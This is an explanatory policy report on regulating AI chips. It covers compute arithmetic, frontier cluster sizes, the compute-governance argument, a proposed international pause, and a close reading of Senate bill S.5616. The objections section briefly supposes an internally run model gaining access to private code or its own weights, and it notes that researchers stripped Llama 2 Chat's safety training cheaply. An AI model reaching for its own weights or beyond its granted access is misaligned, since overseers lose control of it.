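# Federal oversight of AI chips: the case for regulating the hardware that trains frontier AI

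## What are AI chips, and how does their number limit what can be trained?

AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, use tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Some lawmakers and researchers want federal oversight to cover chips that stay in the country as well. The clearest legislative text is a 2024 Senate bill, S.5616, which would have put "covered integrated circuits" under a new office in the Commerce Department. The case for such oversight rests on the fact that training a frontier model takes so much arithmetic that only someone with a great many chips can finish in a useful time.

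The best-known AI chips are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPUs (tensor processing units) and Amazon's Trainium. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the inputs to AI development. Hanna Dohmen, an analyst at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, told the Associated Press that there is no fully agreed definition of an AI chip.

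### What the chip does

A central processing unit (CPU), the ordinary processor in a laptop, is good at long chains of varied instructions in which each step depends on the one before. Nearly all of a neural network's work, by contrast, is multiplying large grids of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) by grids of input and adding up the results. Most of these multiplications don't depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can do them in parallel. In *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* (2020), CSET estimated that AI chips are tens to thousands of times faster and more efficient than CPUs. It attributed this advantage to parallel units, faster access to memory, and the use of low-precision numbers.

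AI chips also gain speed by using less precise numbers. A number stored in 16 bits carries fewer digits than one stored in 64, and multiplying it takes fewer transistors. Neural networks tolerate the rounding. Epoch AI reports that, as a rough rule, halving the precision doubles the speed, and common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or even 4. Nvidia's specifications show how specialised its chips have become. The H100, released in 2022, performs 34 trillion 64-bit operations per second, the kind that many physics simulations need. Rubin, the company's 2026 chip, performs 33 trillion, but it is about four times as fast as the H100 at 16 bits and nearly nine times as fast at 8 bits.

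Some AI chips are more specialized for this arithmetic than others. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by Grunewald and Phenicie, explains that TPUs do little except the matrix multiplications used in neural networks, while Nvidia's GPUs also have circuits for other work, such as genomics.

One reason that training a frontier model takes many chips is memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, fills two terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the model alone takes 25 of them, and training needs more memory for its working data. Engineers therefore connect chips in layers. Four or eight H100s share a server, where Nvidia's NVLink connection moves 900 gigabytes per second between chips, about seven times as much as a standard PCIe slot. Slower network links join the servers into a cluster. In the Rubin generation, the tightly linked unit has grown to a rack of 72 chips,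 which Nvidia describes as behaving like a single accelerator. Ethernet connects the racks and can also link separate sites.

During training, a cluster divides both the model and the data among its chips. Groups of chips process different batches of text, exchange their corrections so that every copy of the model stays the same, and then start on the next batch. This cycle repeats for weeks. Chips sit idle when the exchange is slow, so a cluster without fast links trains models much more slowly than the total speed of its chips suggests.

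Inference means running a finished model to produce output, with its parameters fixed. Each request needs far less computation than a training run, and requests from different users need no coordination, so inference can be spread over many smaller groups of chips. With enough users, the total computation is still enormous. The same hardware can do either job, and Epoch AI's estimates of the computing capacity each leading developer uses cover research, training and inference together.

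### Counting operations, then counting chips

"Compute" means the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one multiplication or one addition. (FLOP/s, with the stroke, is a speed. The two are easy to mix up.) For the main phase of training a language model there is a handy rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

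A token is a word or part of a word. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass through the network, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. A backward pass then calculates how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. Inference needs only the forward pass, so it takes about two operations per parameter for each token.

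A trillion-parameter model trained on 17 trillion tokens thus takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^26 operations. American laws and bills repeatedly use that number as a compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, the rule should count only that active fraction. The rule also leaves out later training phases in which the model practises on problems, so their compute has to be added separately.

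The number of chips needed for a training run of 10^26 operations depends on the speed of each chip. Nvidia's specification sheet lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with an asterisk because the figure assumes sparsity, a feature that skips over zeros in specially prepared networks. Ordinary training does not use sparsity, so the relevant speed is half that, about 989 trillion, or roughly 10^15 operations per second. Epoch AI makes the same correction to the chip's 8-bit figure.

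No cluster reaches that peak for long, because chips wait for data and for each other. At 40% utilisation, a common planning assumption, one H100 delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and would need about 7,900 years to reach 10^26 operations. In 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, it would complete 3.1 × 10^21, so reaching 10^26 in that time would take about 32,000 chips.

At the H100's release price of $34,000, the chips alone would cost about $1.1 billion. Renting them for a single run would cost far less, around $140 million at the $1.90 to $2.20 per chip-hour that Epoch AI used in costing a 2025 model. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts. With the same analysis's allowances for other equipment and cooling, the cluster would need roughly 55 megawatts at peak.

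A fixed threshold corresponds to fewer chips with every generation. The Next Web's *Nvidia says Vera Rubin is in full production* (2026) reported that Rubin systems were shipping to OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and others. Nvidia rates Rubin at 4 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second, without the sparsity bonus. At that speed, the same run would take about 8,000 Rubin chips, or 112 racks. At 8-bit precision, which some developers already use for much of their training, the chip is rated at 17.5 × 10^15, and the number needed falls to about 1,800 chips in 26 racks. This assumes utilisation stays at 40%, which is harder to achieve when arithmetic speeds up more than the links between chips.

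A developer short of chips could in principle train for longer, but Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months are sub-optimal on economic grounds. Even over nine months, the 10^26 run would need nearly 11,000 H100s. According to an Epoch AI analysis that Grunewald and Phenicie cite, longer runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute, larger numbers of chips for 40%, and better chips for the remaining 27%. If the trend toward longer runs holds, frontier runs will reach nine months around 2027, and further growth would then have to come from more or better chips.

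### The largest runs and clusters in 2026

The largest training run that Epoch AI has estimated is that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to 114,000 chips running for 90 days, and cost $490 million. These figures imply that each chip averaged 5.6 × 10^14 operations per second, about 40% more than in the worked example. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take 23,000 chips rather than 32,000. The difference may not mean much, since Epoch AI warns that its inputs rest largely on vague public statements by xAI.

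Outsiders often have to estimate how much computation was used to train a model. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* describes estimates based on the type of hardware and the training time, the cost of the training run, or the finished model's benchmark scores.

Grok 4 is probably no longer the largest training run. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Extrapolating that rate from Grok 4's release in July 2025 puts the largest runs of late 2026 near 5 × 10^27. SpaceX's share prospectus, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted in May, states that Grok 5 was then in training at the company's Colossus II site. Runs above 10^26 are also no longer rare. The first in Epoch AI's dataset was Grok-3, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects around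 30 such models by the start of 2027.

The evidence about the buildings is better because satellites can photograph them. Epoch AI combines satellite images with permits and company disclosures to estimate each site's capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match its peak speed. The last column below applies the worked example's assumptions to each site, as if all its chips were used for one training run.

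| Site | Owner | H100-equivalents | Power for computing equipment (MW) | Days to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | 2.0 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle, for OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 | 2.8 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 | 3.5 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 676 | 3.8 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 | 3.8 |

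The last column shows the most that the sites could do. Epoch AI cautions that a data centre might not serve as one training cluster even if all of its servers share a network, and much of this capacity goes to inference and research. However, developers can link several campuses for one run, which is uncommon but has worked below the frontier. The dataset is also incomplete. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page put its coverage at an estimated 44% of global AI compute in September 2026.

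In September 2024 the largest known site held the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, and the record has since doubled about every seven months. The companies in the table now have enough chips for a 10^26 run. Their supply still limits how far beyond that they can go, and how many such runs they can do while also serving their customers. For almost everyone else, getting 32,000 H100s, or a few thousand of the newest chips, is still a serious obstacle.

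### From design to rental, and the federal bodies involved

Several companies handle an AI chip before it trains anything. A company such as Nvidia or Google designs the circuit, which can take a year or more. A fabrication plant, usually owned by Taiwan's TSMC, prints the circuit onto silicon wafers, and packaging then joins the cut chip to its high-speed memory. Manufacturers including Dell, Supermicro and Foxconn, all named in GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* (2026), assemble the packaged chips into servers and racks. The designer or the server maker sells the equipment to a cloud company, an AI developer or a reseller, although Google has mostly kept its TPUs for its own data centres. The buyer installs the equipment in a data centre with enough power and cooling; the newest racks need liquid cooling.

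A company can also train on chips it rents. Cloud providers sell computing time over the internet, which is called infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS). Under one agreement, described in the SpaceX prospectus that Willison quoted, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for capacity at the two Colossus sites. Chips stay useful for years. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, and older chips still do smaller jobs after that.

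Two of the most important federal bodies are in the Commerce Department. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls. It writes the rules on which chips need an export licence, decides on applications and investigates violations. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops measurements and voluntary standards, and has no comparable licensing power. NIST also houses the government's centre for testing AI models, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Congress sets both agencies' legal powers and budgets, and only Congress could create a permanent new office with statutory powers like the one S.5616 proposed.

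## Why would a government oversee the chips as well as the models?

The usual case for overseeing chips combines a fact about training with a claim about what governments can realistically watch. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, set it out at length. The 19 authors, five of them at OpenAI, did not recommend particular policies, and they noted that they disagreed about which ones would be desirable. Their argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

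1. The most capable models take far more computation to train than other models do.
2. A government can find, count and withhold the chips that supply this computation, which it can't easily do with the other ingredients of AI.
3. Some harms from these models would be too large to put right afterwards, and rules on how people use a finished model would come too late to prevent them.
4. Oversight can stay narrow enough to leave ordinary computing alone.

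Therefore, a government that wants to prevent those harms has good reason to oversee large concentrations of AI chips alongside the models.

The link between training compute and capability is well supported but imprecise. Training compute has grown much faster than the cost of computation has fallen. Sastry and colleagues report that the computation a dollar buys doubled only every two years or more, so most of the growth came from developers spending more, which they kept doing because larger runs produced better models. "Scaling laws" describe how a language model's error in predicting the next word falls smoothly as training compute rises, but skill at a particular task can still jump without warning. Compute is therefore a good way to identify which training runs deserve attention, though it doesn't reliably predict what the finished model can do.

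### Four properties of compute

A large AI cluster is hard to hide because it draws so much power. The 2024 paper's example, an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s, would draw more than 25 megawatts. Colossus 2, the largest site in Epoch AI's data, draws about 50 times as much, so frontier clusters have become easier to detect.

Smaller sites are harder to find. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think intelligence services could probably locate sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites of 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. By that standard, a run of 10^26 operations on 32,000 H100s would be easy to spot. The same run on 26 racks of Rubin chips might not be, since observers look for floor space and power. Even if they found the building, they would need the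 operator's records to know what runs inside it.

Chips are **excludable**, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary. One person's use of a chip also leaves less capacity for everyone else. Once data, algorithms or finished models get out, it is hard to keep others from using them, and one person's use doesn't leave less for the rest. Training a trillion-parameter model might occupy those 32,000 H100s for 90 days, but its weights (the trained parameters) take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A thief can copy them without removing the original, and a developer who publishes them can't take them back. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

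**Quantifiability.** Officials can count chips, and each model of chip has a known speed, memory and link bandwidth. Researchers' talent has no comparable measure. But officials can't tell from a cluster's capacity how much computation went into a particular model, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that there is no fully standardised way to measure that computation. Without the developer's logs, outsiders can make only rough estimates, like the one for Grok 4.

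A few companies dominate several steps in making AI chips, so rules on those companies could reach most of the supply. The market shares in the 2024 paper are now old. Counterpoint Research, a market analysis firm, has newer figures for fabrication, and its *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) provides them for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with an AI chip. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) provides them for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns.

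| Step | Leading companies | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, whose chips supply most of the world's AI compute | 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Fabrication for other firms, all chip types | TSMC 75%, Samsung 6%, SMIC 5% | Q3 2026 | Counterpoint Research |
| EUV lithography | ASML, the only commercial maker | June 2026 | Low and colleagues |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | Q2 2026 | Counterpoint Research |
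| Ownership of AI compute | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, 71% together | Q4 2025 | Epoch AI |

Design is less concentrated than the 2024 paper suggested. The paper put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPUs at more than 90%, but that category leaves out Google's TPUs. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025 because of its TPUs. Fabrication has become more concentrated. TSMC's share was 65% in the second quarter of 2024, and it is probably higher for AI chips than for chips in general, since in 2020 it had about 90% of the contract market at the most advanced sizes. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) describes a challenge from Intel and Samsung, which both brought 2-nanometre chips to market before TSMC. Those chips were processors for laptops and phones, though, and Samsung's share of contract manufacturing has since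 fallen.

Samsung may have overtaken SK Hynix in sales of high-bandwidth memory in the third quarter. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reported an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein of $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix. Which of them leads matters little to a regulator, because the same three firms supply the market, but a new supplier would matter more. China's CXMT went from 4% to 10% of the wider memory market in a year, but it does not yet appear in the high-bandwidth figures.

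Lithography is the narrowest point in the chip supply chain. ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, and each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components. Low and colleagues argue from ASML's history that forecasts of commercial-scale Chinese machines should start from the late 2030s for EUV and the mid-2030s for immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV), an older technology. Six weeks later, The Straits Times published *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). If those machines work well in volume, the DUV forecast was wrong by most of a decade, but a single source's account of early production isn't enough to establish that. For EUV, Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026) covered Chinese claims of a breakthrough in October. ASML's monopoly will probably last through the first years of any law Congress passes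 soon.

Among these companies, TSMC is Taiwanese, ASML is Dutch, and SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean. Washington can influence them through export rules and diplomacy. For overseeing chips already in the country, the concentration in design and ownership is more useful, because Nvidia and the five largest owners are all American.

The supply of finished models is also concentrated. Sastry and colleagues count only tens of organisations developing AI at the frontier, and they rate a trained model high on concentration, medium on excludability, and low on detectability and quantifiability. A government could regulate those organisations, and the argument from the four properties doesn't rule that out. Overseeing chips as well gives the regulator a second set of records, because chip sellers and cloud providers know who has the hardware, so it does not have to rely on the developer alone.

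### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues group the possible uses of these properties into three functions. Visibility means knowing who is developing AI and on what scale, for example through reports from cloud providers or a register of chips. Allocation means changing who gets compute. A government might subsidise compute for academic researchers, refuse it to a hostile state, or pool it in an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre.

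Enforcement means stopping or punishing violations of a rule. A simple method is to cut an offender off from chips or cloud services. More ambitious methods would build the rule into the hardware, with chips that won't link into large clusters or that stop working when a digital licence expires. The paper describes these ideas as highly speculative. By contrast, the US government has already tried reporting duties and export refusals.

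### What different advocates want it for

People who favour chip oversight want it for quite different reasons, and the reason determines how much hardware a law has to cover.

Early warning requires the least oversight, because companies only have to report large training runs and computing clusters. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, told companies to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences). It also told owners to report any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with fast internal links. That is about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, so only a handful of companies would have had to report clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

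The existing export controls aim to keep AI capability from adversaries. To do this, the government has to watch every shipment of advanced chips, even small ones, because smugglers can combine them later. Sastry and colleagues point out that the government can't reliably see what an exported chip is doing, so it restricts whole countries and organisations, which hinders harmless research too. Some analysts worry that the controls push China to build its own supply chain faster. Others reply that China was working on this long before the controls began.

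A third group mainly wants rules on models and sees chips as a way to enforce those rules. In 2023, Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and others discussed licences for frontier AI development. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, looked at cloud providers, which could, for instance, refuse a developer the compute for a large deployment until the developer submits audit results. Unlike early warning, this requires an office with the power to cut off a company's compute.

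The most demanding purpose of overseeing chips is to verify an international limit or pause on AI development. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, have written the fullest plan for one. They believe that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at all cognitive tasks, could wipe out humanity if companies build it before anyone knows how to control it. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress toward it, possibly for decades. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Neither government would trust the other to comply, so their draft agreement of November 2025 relies on counting and inspecting chips.

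The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. These limits are very low. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took roughly 500 times the 10^24 limit. Between 50 and 100 models had passed that limit by mid-2025. For models that predate the agreement, the draft would ban further training above 10^23 operations.

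To enforce these limits, the draft would require owners to keep any group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared facility open to inspectors. The cap is 16 because, at 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, that many H100s would reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations in 7.3 days but would need two years to reach the ban threshold of 10^24. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore evade monitoring, but a banned run would be impractical. A single 72-chip Rubin rack is about 18 times the cap.

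Governments would have 120 days to find, register and consolidate all such clusters. They would then update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Owners would keep their chips, though those with small clusters might have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely. The proposal requires physical inspection because current chips have weak security features. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop hardware that inspectors could trust from a distance.

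Locating the millions of existing chips may be the hardest part. The paper suggests using sales records, power consumption, intelligence work and whistleblowers, but acknowledges that a 16-chip threshold will be difficult to enforce. It also says chip limits would not be enough on their own, because better algorithms let developers do more with less compute. Its draft agreement therefore restricts some AI research too, a much bigger intrusion than anything in the American bills on chips. The paper acknowledges that the political will for these measures doesn't exist yet and proposes starting with transparency measures. A domestic register built for early warning would supply some of the information that such an agreement needs, so people who disagree about a pause could still support it.

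### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that computing is a general-purpose resource. Chips run payrolls, hospitals and film studios as well as AI laboratories, and Sastry and colleagues cite a government estimate that the digital economy makes up 10% of US output. They also cite Adam Thierer and Jeremy Howard on the worry that licensing access to compute would shut out competitors and concentrate power. Sastry and colleagues compare chips to uranium, another physical input that governments track, but admit that enriched uranium has a much narrower set of uses than a capable AI model. Uranium is also radioactive, which makes it easier to detect at a border.

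They reply that AI chips are a small and separate category. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. A law limited to large clusters of AI chips would not apply to phones, laptops or game consoles.

This answers the worry about computing in general better than the worry about AI computing. Epoch AI reports that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the frontier developers, so a law covering all AI chips would reach many businesses that never train a frontier model. A high size threshold would spare most of them at first. Sastry and colleagues concede that a sceptic could expect even a high threshold to cover a sizeable part of the industry eventually, as everyone uses more compute. But Epoch AI thinks the top developers may take a much larger share of AI compute within a few years, which would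 make large clusters a better sign of frontier work.

Another objection is that harm comes from use, so the law should punish harmful uses or hold the manufacturer liable, as it does for most products, rather than license inputs such as chips. Sastry and colleagues expect rules on the use of AI too, but they doubt that such rules would be enough. A single copy of a model runs on relatively few chips, so officials could not find every copy, least of all the stolen ones. Small-scale use can also do disproportionate damage. One person with one copy might design a dangerous pathogen and share the design, and a model that a company runs only internally might still gain access to private code or its own weights. Sastry and colleagues would reserve controls on compute for harms so large that no one could pay for them afterwards.

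That answer is reasonable for very large models, but some dangerous models may be small. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than human experts can, took less than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 needed. Researchers also removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. Oversight of large clusters would miss both cases, and Sastry and colleagues say that such models need other policies.

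The last objection is that hardware oversight invites overreach. Records of who computes what can expose private lives and trade secrets, and a central store of them would attract spies. A hacker could hijack a remote off-switch, and large companies could lobby a licensing office to keep rivals out. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge these risks, calling compute governance "a double-edged sword". They recommend that lawmakers exempt small-scale computing, limit what officials may ask for, review thresholds at least once a year, and provide for judicial review and internal inspectors, in statute where possible.

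Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse their monitoring system, but argue that the alternative is worse. Without a halt, they expect perhaps one to ten people to control a superintelligent system. This argument depends on their forecast. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is coming would see little benefit to justify the burden of inspecting every cluster above 16 chips, but might still accept a reporting requirement that starts at 100,000 chips.

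## What would the 2024 Senate bill have let a federal office do about chips?

S.5616 would have required chip sellers to identify their foreign customers and report the worrying ones to a new office in the Commerce Department. The office could have stopped a company from releasing an AI model, but it would have had no express power to stop the sale of a chip. Congress never voted on the bill, but anyone drafting a chip-oversight law is likely to start from its text and could easily copy some of its gaps by accident.

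### From the framework to the bill

The bill began with a letter that Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King (2024) sent to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group in April 2024, along with a two-page *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*. The senators worried that future models could help someone build biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons, and they cited testimony that the government might lack the legal authority to respond.

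The first of the framework's three parts covered hardware. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing hardware for AI would report big purchases or heavy use to an oversight body and vet their customers, "particularly with respect to foreign persons". Under the second part, companies would notify the oversight body before starting to train a frontier model. Under the third, they would need a licence before releasing it. The senators left open whether the oversight body would be the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or an interagency body modelled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks.

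Congress would probably have had to act whichever body was chosen. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models and critical hardware would almost certainly need new legislation, although existing laws could achieve some of its goals.

On 19 December 2024 the four senators, joined by Maggie Hassan, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S.5616). Moran said they had taken feedback from the technology industry, government and others. The bill was weaker than the framework in several places.

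| | Framework, April 2024 | S.5616, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and cloud rental | Report large purchases or usage; vet customers, foreign ones especially | Vet foreign customers only; report those that might threaten national security |
| Before training | Notify the oversight body | No notice |
| Before release | Obtain a licence | Test the model and send notice; the office may review and prohibit |
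| Risks | Biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear | The same four, plus radiological |
| Oversight body | Four options | New office in the Commerce Department |

The most important loss for chips is in the first row. If an American company bought 50,000 AI chips, the seller would have had to report the sale to the government under the framework, but not under the bill.

The bill was broader than the framework in having no minimum size. The customer checks would have applied to the sale of even one covered chip to a foreign buyer, and to every infrastructure-as-a-service provider with foreign customers. The definition of infrastructure as a service included ordinary cloud storage and processing, so a small firm renting web servers to a foreign business would have had to run the same kind of check as a company renting out thousands of GPUs, unless the office wrote lighter standards for it.

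### The Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office

The Commerce Department would have had 180 days to set up the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. An under secretary with national security experience, appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate, would have run it. Eight agencies, including BIS, NIST, the Energy Department and the National Security Agency, would each have lent it at least one employee for a year or more. The under secretary could also have hired up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules on appointment and pay, which would have helped the office compete with AI companies for staff.

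The bill authorised $50 million for the office as a single sum rather than an annual budget, and Congress would still have had to provide the money later. The sum is about a tenth of what Epoch AI estimates xAI spent on training Grok 4.

The office's remit covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and the under secretary could not require developers to test for any others. A study every two years could cover unforeseen dangers, but it would lead only to a report to Congress.

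Chips were a small part of this design. S.5616 lists four purposes for the office, none of which mentions hardware. The staff had to include experts in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics, but not in semiconductors or export enforcement, although the under secretary could add fields. BIS staff on loan would presumably have filled some of that gap. The sponsors' announcement, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Senator Maggie Hassan's office, described customer checks for cloud providers but left out chip sellers.

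### One chip sale

The bill defined covered integrated circuits by their export-control classification numbers. If a company incorporated in Singapore ordered 1,000 H100s, worth about $34 million, from a server maker in Texas, those chips would be covered.

1. The seller establishes that the buyer is a "foreign person". If it isn't, the customer checks don't apply and the process ends here.
2. The seller collects the buyer's name, its internet address where relevant, the place where the chips will be used, and information on beneficial ownership, meaning the people who ultimately own the company. The under secretary and the head of BIS could add other questions.
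3. The seller keeps these records and protects any private or proprietary information in them. The office would set the retention period, since the bill has none.
4. If the customer or the transaction could pose a national security risk, the seller reports it. The office would have to work out what counts as a risk and how quickly the report is due.
5. Separately, the seller reports to the office on how it is carrying out the checks.

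The seller then ships the chips, as long as it has any export licence BIS requires. The bill gives the office no waiting period to review a suspicious sale and no procedure for approving or refusing one.

The office also wouldn't have built a register of chips. The reports in steps 4 and 5 cover suspicious transactions and the seller's compliance, so the records of ordinary sales would stay with the seller. The bill calls for information on where the buyer will use the chips, but doesn't require anyone to report a later move. If the Singaporean company resold them, it might count as a "seller" with its own duties, but the bill doesn't define that word or explain how the office would enforce those duties abroad.

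The remaining hardware duty would have applied to owners of very large data centres, starting at about 100,000 H100s. Owners of any nationality would have had to report their name and each site's location, but not how many chips were inside or who was using them.

### One model

The bill set out a much fuller procedure for models than for chips. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology or cybersecurity. The sponsors described these models as "still yet to be developed". Grok-3, the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass that threshold, appeared two months later.

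While building such a model, a developer would have to follow federal standards for cybersecurity and for red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. Before release, the developer would run an evaluation designed by the office, a "take-home test" in the sponsors' words. The test would measure whether someone with the model could create one of the five kinds of threat more easily than someone without access to any such model. The developer would send in the results with written notice that it wanted to release the model.

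The under secretary could then open a review, which had to end within 90 days of the office accepting the notice. Officials would grade the test results against a published standard, could ask for more material, and would decide whether the developer had done enough to reduce the risks. If it hadn't, the under secretary could prohibit release but had to explain why. The developer could ask for a second review of up to 90 days and could appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who had another 90 days to decide. A developer that used every step and won only at the end could wait about nine months.

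The sponsors' announcement promised a "presumption of approval", but the bill doesn't use those words or tell officials to favour approval once they start a review. Its deadlines would have had a similar effect, though, because a model could go ahead if the office did nothing. The under secretary would have lost the power to prohibit it unless they notified the developer within five days of finishing the review.

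The procedure has other weak points:

- The developer didn't have to wait. The bill prohibits the release of a model that the under secretary has already prohibited, but it doesn't forbid release while a review is under way. A developer could send in its notice and publish the weights the next day, after which a prohibition would achieve very little. The Secretary could have closed this gap with a regulation on timing.
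- "Deploy" means giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. A company could use a dangerous model internally for as long as it liked.
- A model counted as covered only if it "is accessible to users in the United States". Read literally, that leaves out a model that nobody can use yet, even though the whole review is supposed to happen before release. The drafters presumably meant models intended for American users.

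### What the office could block, and the penalties

The difference between chips and models is clearest when the duties and penalties are next to each other.

| Who | Duties | What the office could block | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sellers and cloud providers | Check foreign customers, keep records, report | Nothing expressly | $1 million a day |
| Owners of very large data centres | Report location and owner | Nothing expressly | $1 million a day |
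| Developers of covered models | Follow safety and security standards, test, give notice | Release of the model | $1 million a day; ten years in prison for knowingly releasing a prohibited model |

The prison term applies only to that act. A chip seller who deliberately ignored the customer checks would face only a fine under this bill. That fine could be large. A full year at the maximum rate would be $365 million, slightly more than the price of 10,000 H100s. A daily fine suits a continuing failure, such as never setting up a system of checks, but it is less clear how many days of breach to count when a seller skips the checks on one sale.

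The under secretary might have found indirect ways to stop a sale. The bill lists what the customer-check standards must contain "at a minimum", so the office could have tried to add a duty to turn away certain buyers. But a court might well have ruled that the power to require customer checks doesn't include the power to decide who can buy. The Attorney General could also have asked a federal court for "appropriate relief", which might have included an order against a seller that refused to do the checks. Such an order wouldn't have applied to a seller that did them properly, even if its customer seemed dangerous.

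The more practical way to block a sale was through BIS. The office had to coordinate with BIS and could pass on a suspicious report, and BIS could then refuse a licence if the chips were leaving the country and needed one. That may be why the sponsors saw no need for a second power to block sales. However, export licensing does not stop a worrying buyer who plans to use the chips within the United States.

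### Who counts as foreign

Such a buyer could probably avoid the checks anyway. S.5616 defines a "foreign person" as anyone who isn't a "United States person". That second term is broad and includes citizens and permanent residents, any entity organised under the law of the United States or one of its states, and "a person in the United States".

If the owners of the Singaporean company set up a subsidiary in Delaware and placed the same order through it, the seller would have no duty to collect anything. The subsidiary would be a United States person, because that status depends on the law under which a company is organised, not on who owns it. Beneficial ownership is the one item on the list that would reveal the foreign owners, but the seller has to ask about it only after concluding that the customer is foreign.

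The same trick works for renting chips from a cloud provider, and partly works for the data-centre reports. If the Delaware company built a site large enough to report, it would have to name itself as the owner.

The phrase "a person in the United States" could widen the gap. The bill defines a person as an individual or an entity, so a foreign citizen on a short visit would seem to qualify, and a foreign company with an office in New York could argue that it does too. An American cloud company's Irish subsidiary would have to answer all the questions, because an entity organised under Irish law is a foreign person. The bill would therefore have checked some of the least worrying customers, while anyone could have avoided the checks by paying to incorporate in the United States.

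The checks would still have some use. Some buyers of concern wouldn't bother with a shell company, and orders from honest foreign customers would show the office what normal trade looks like, making odd orders easier to spot. Export law would also still apply if the Delaware company shipped the chips abroad. But customer checks are meant to catch determined buyers, who could use a shell company to get around them.

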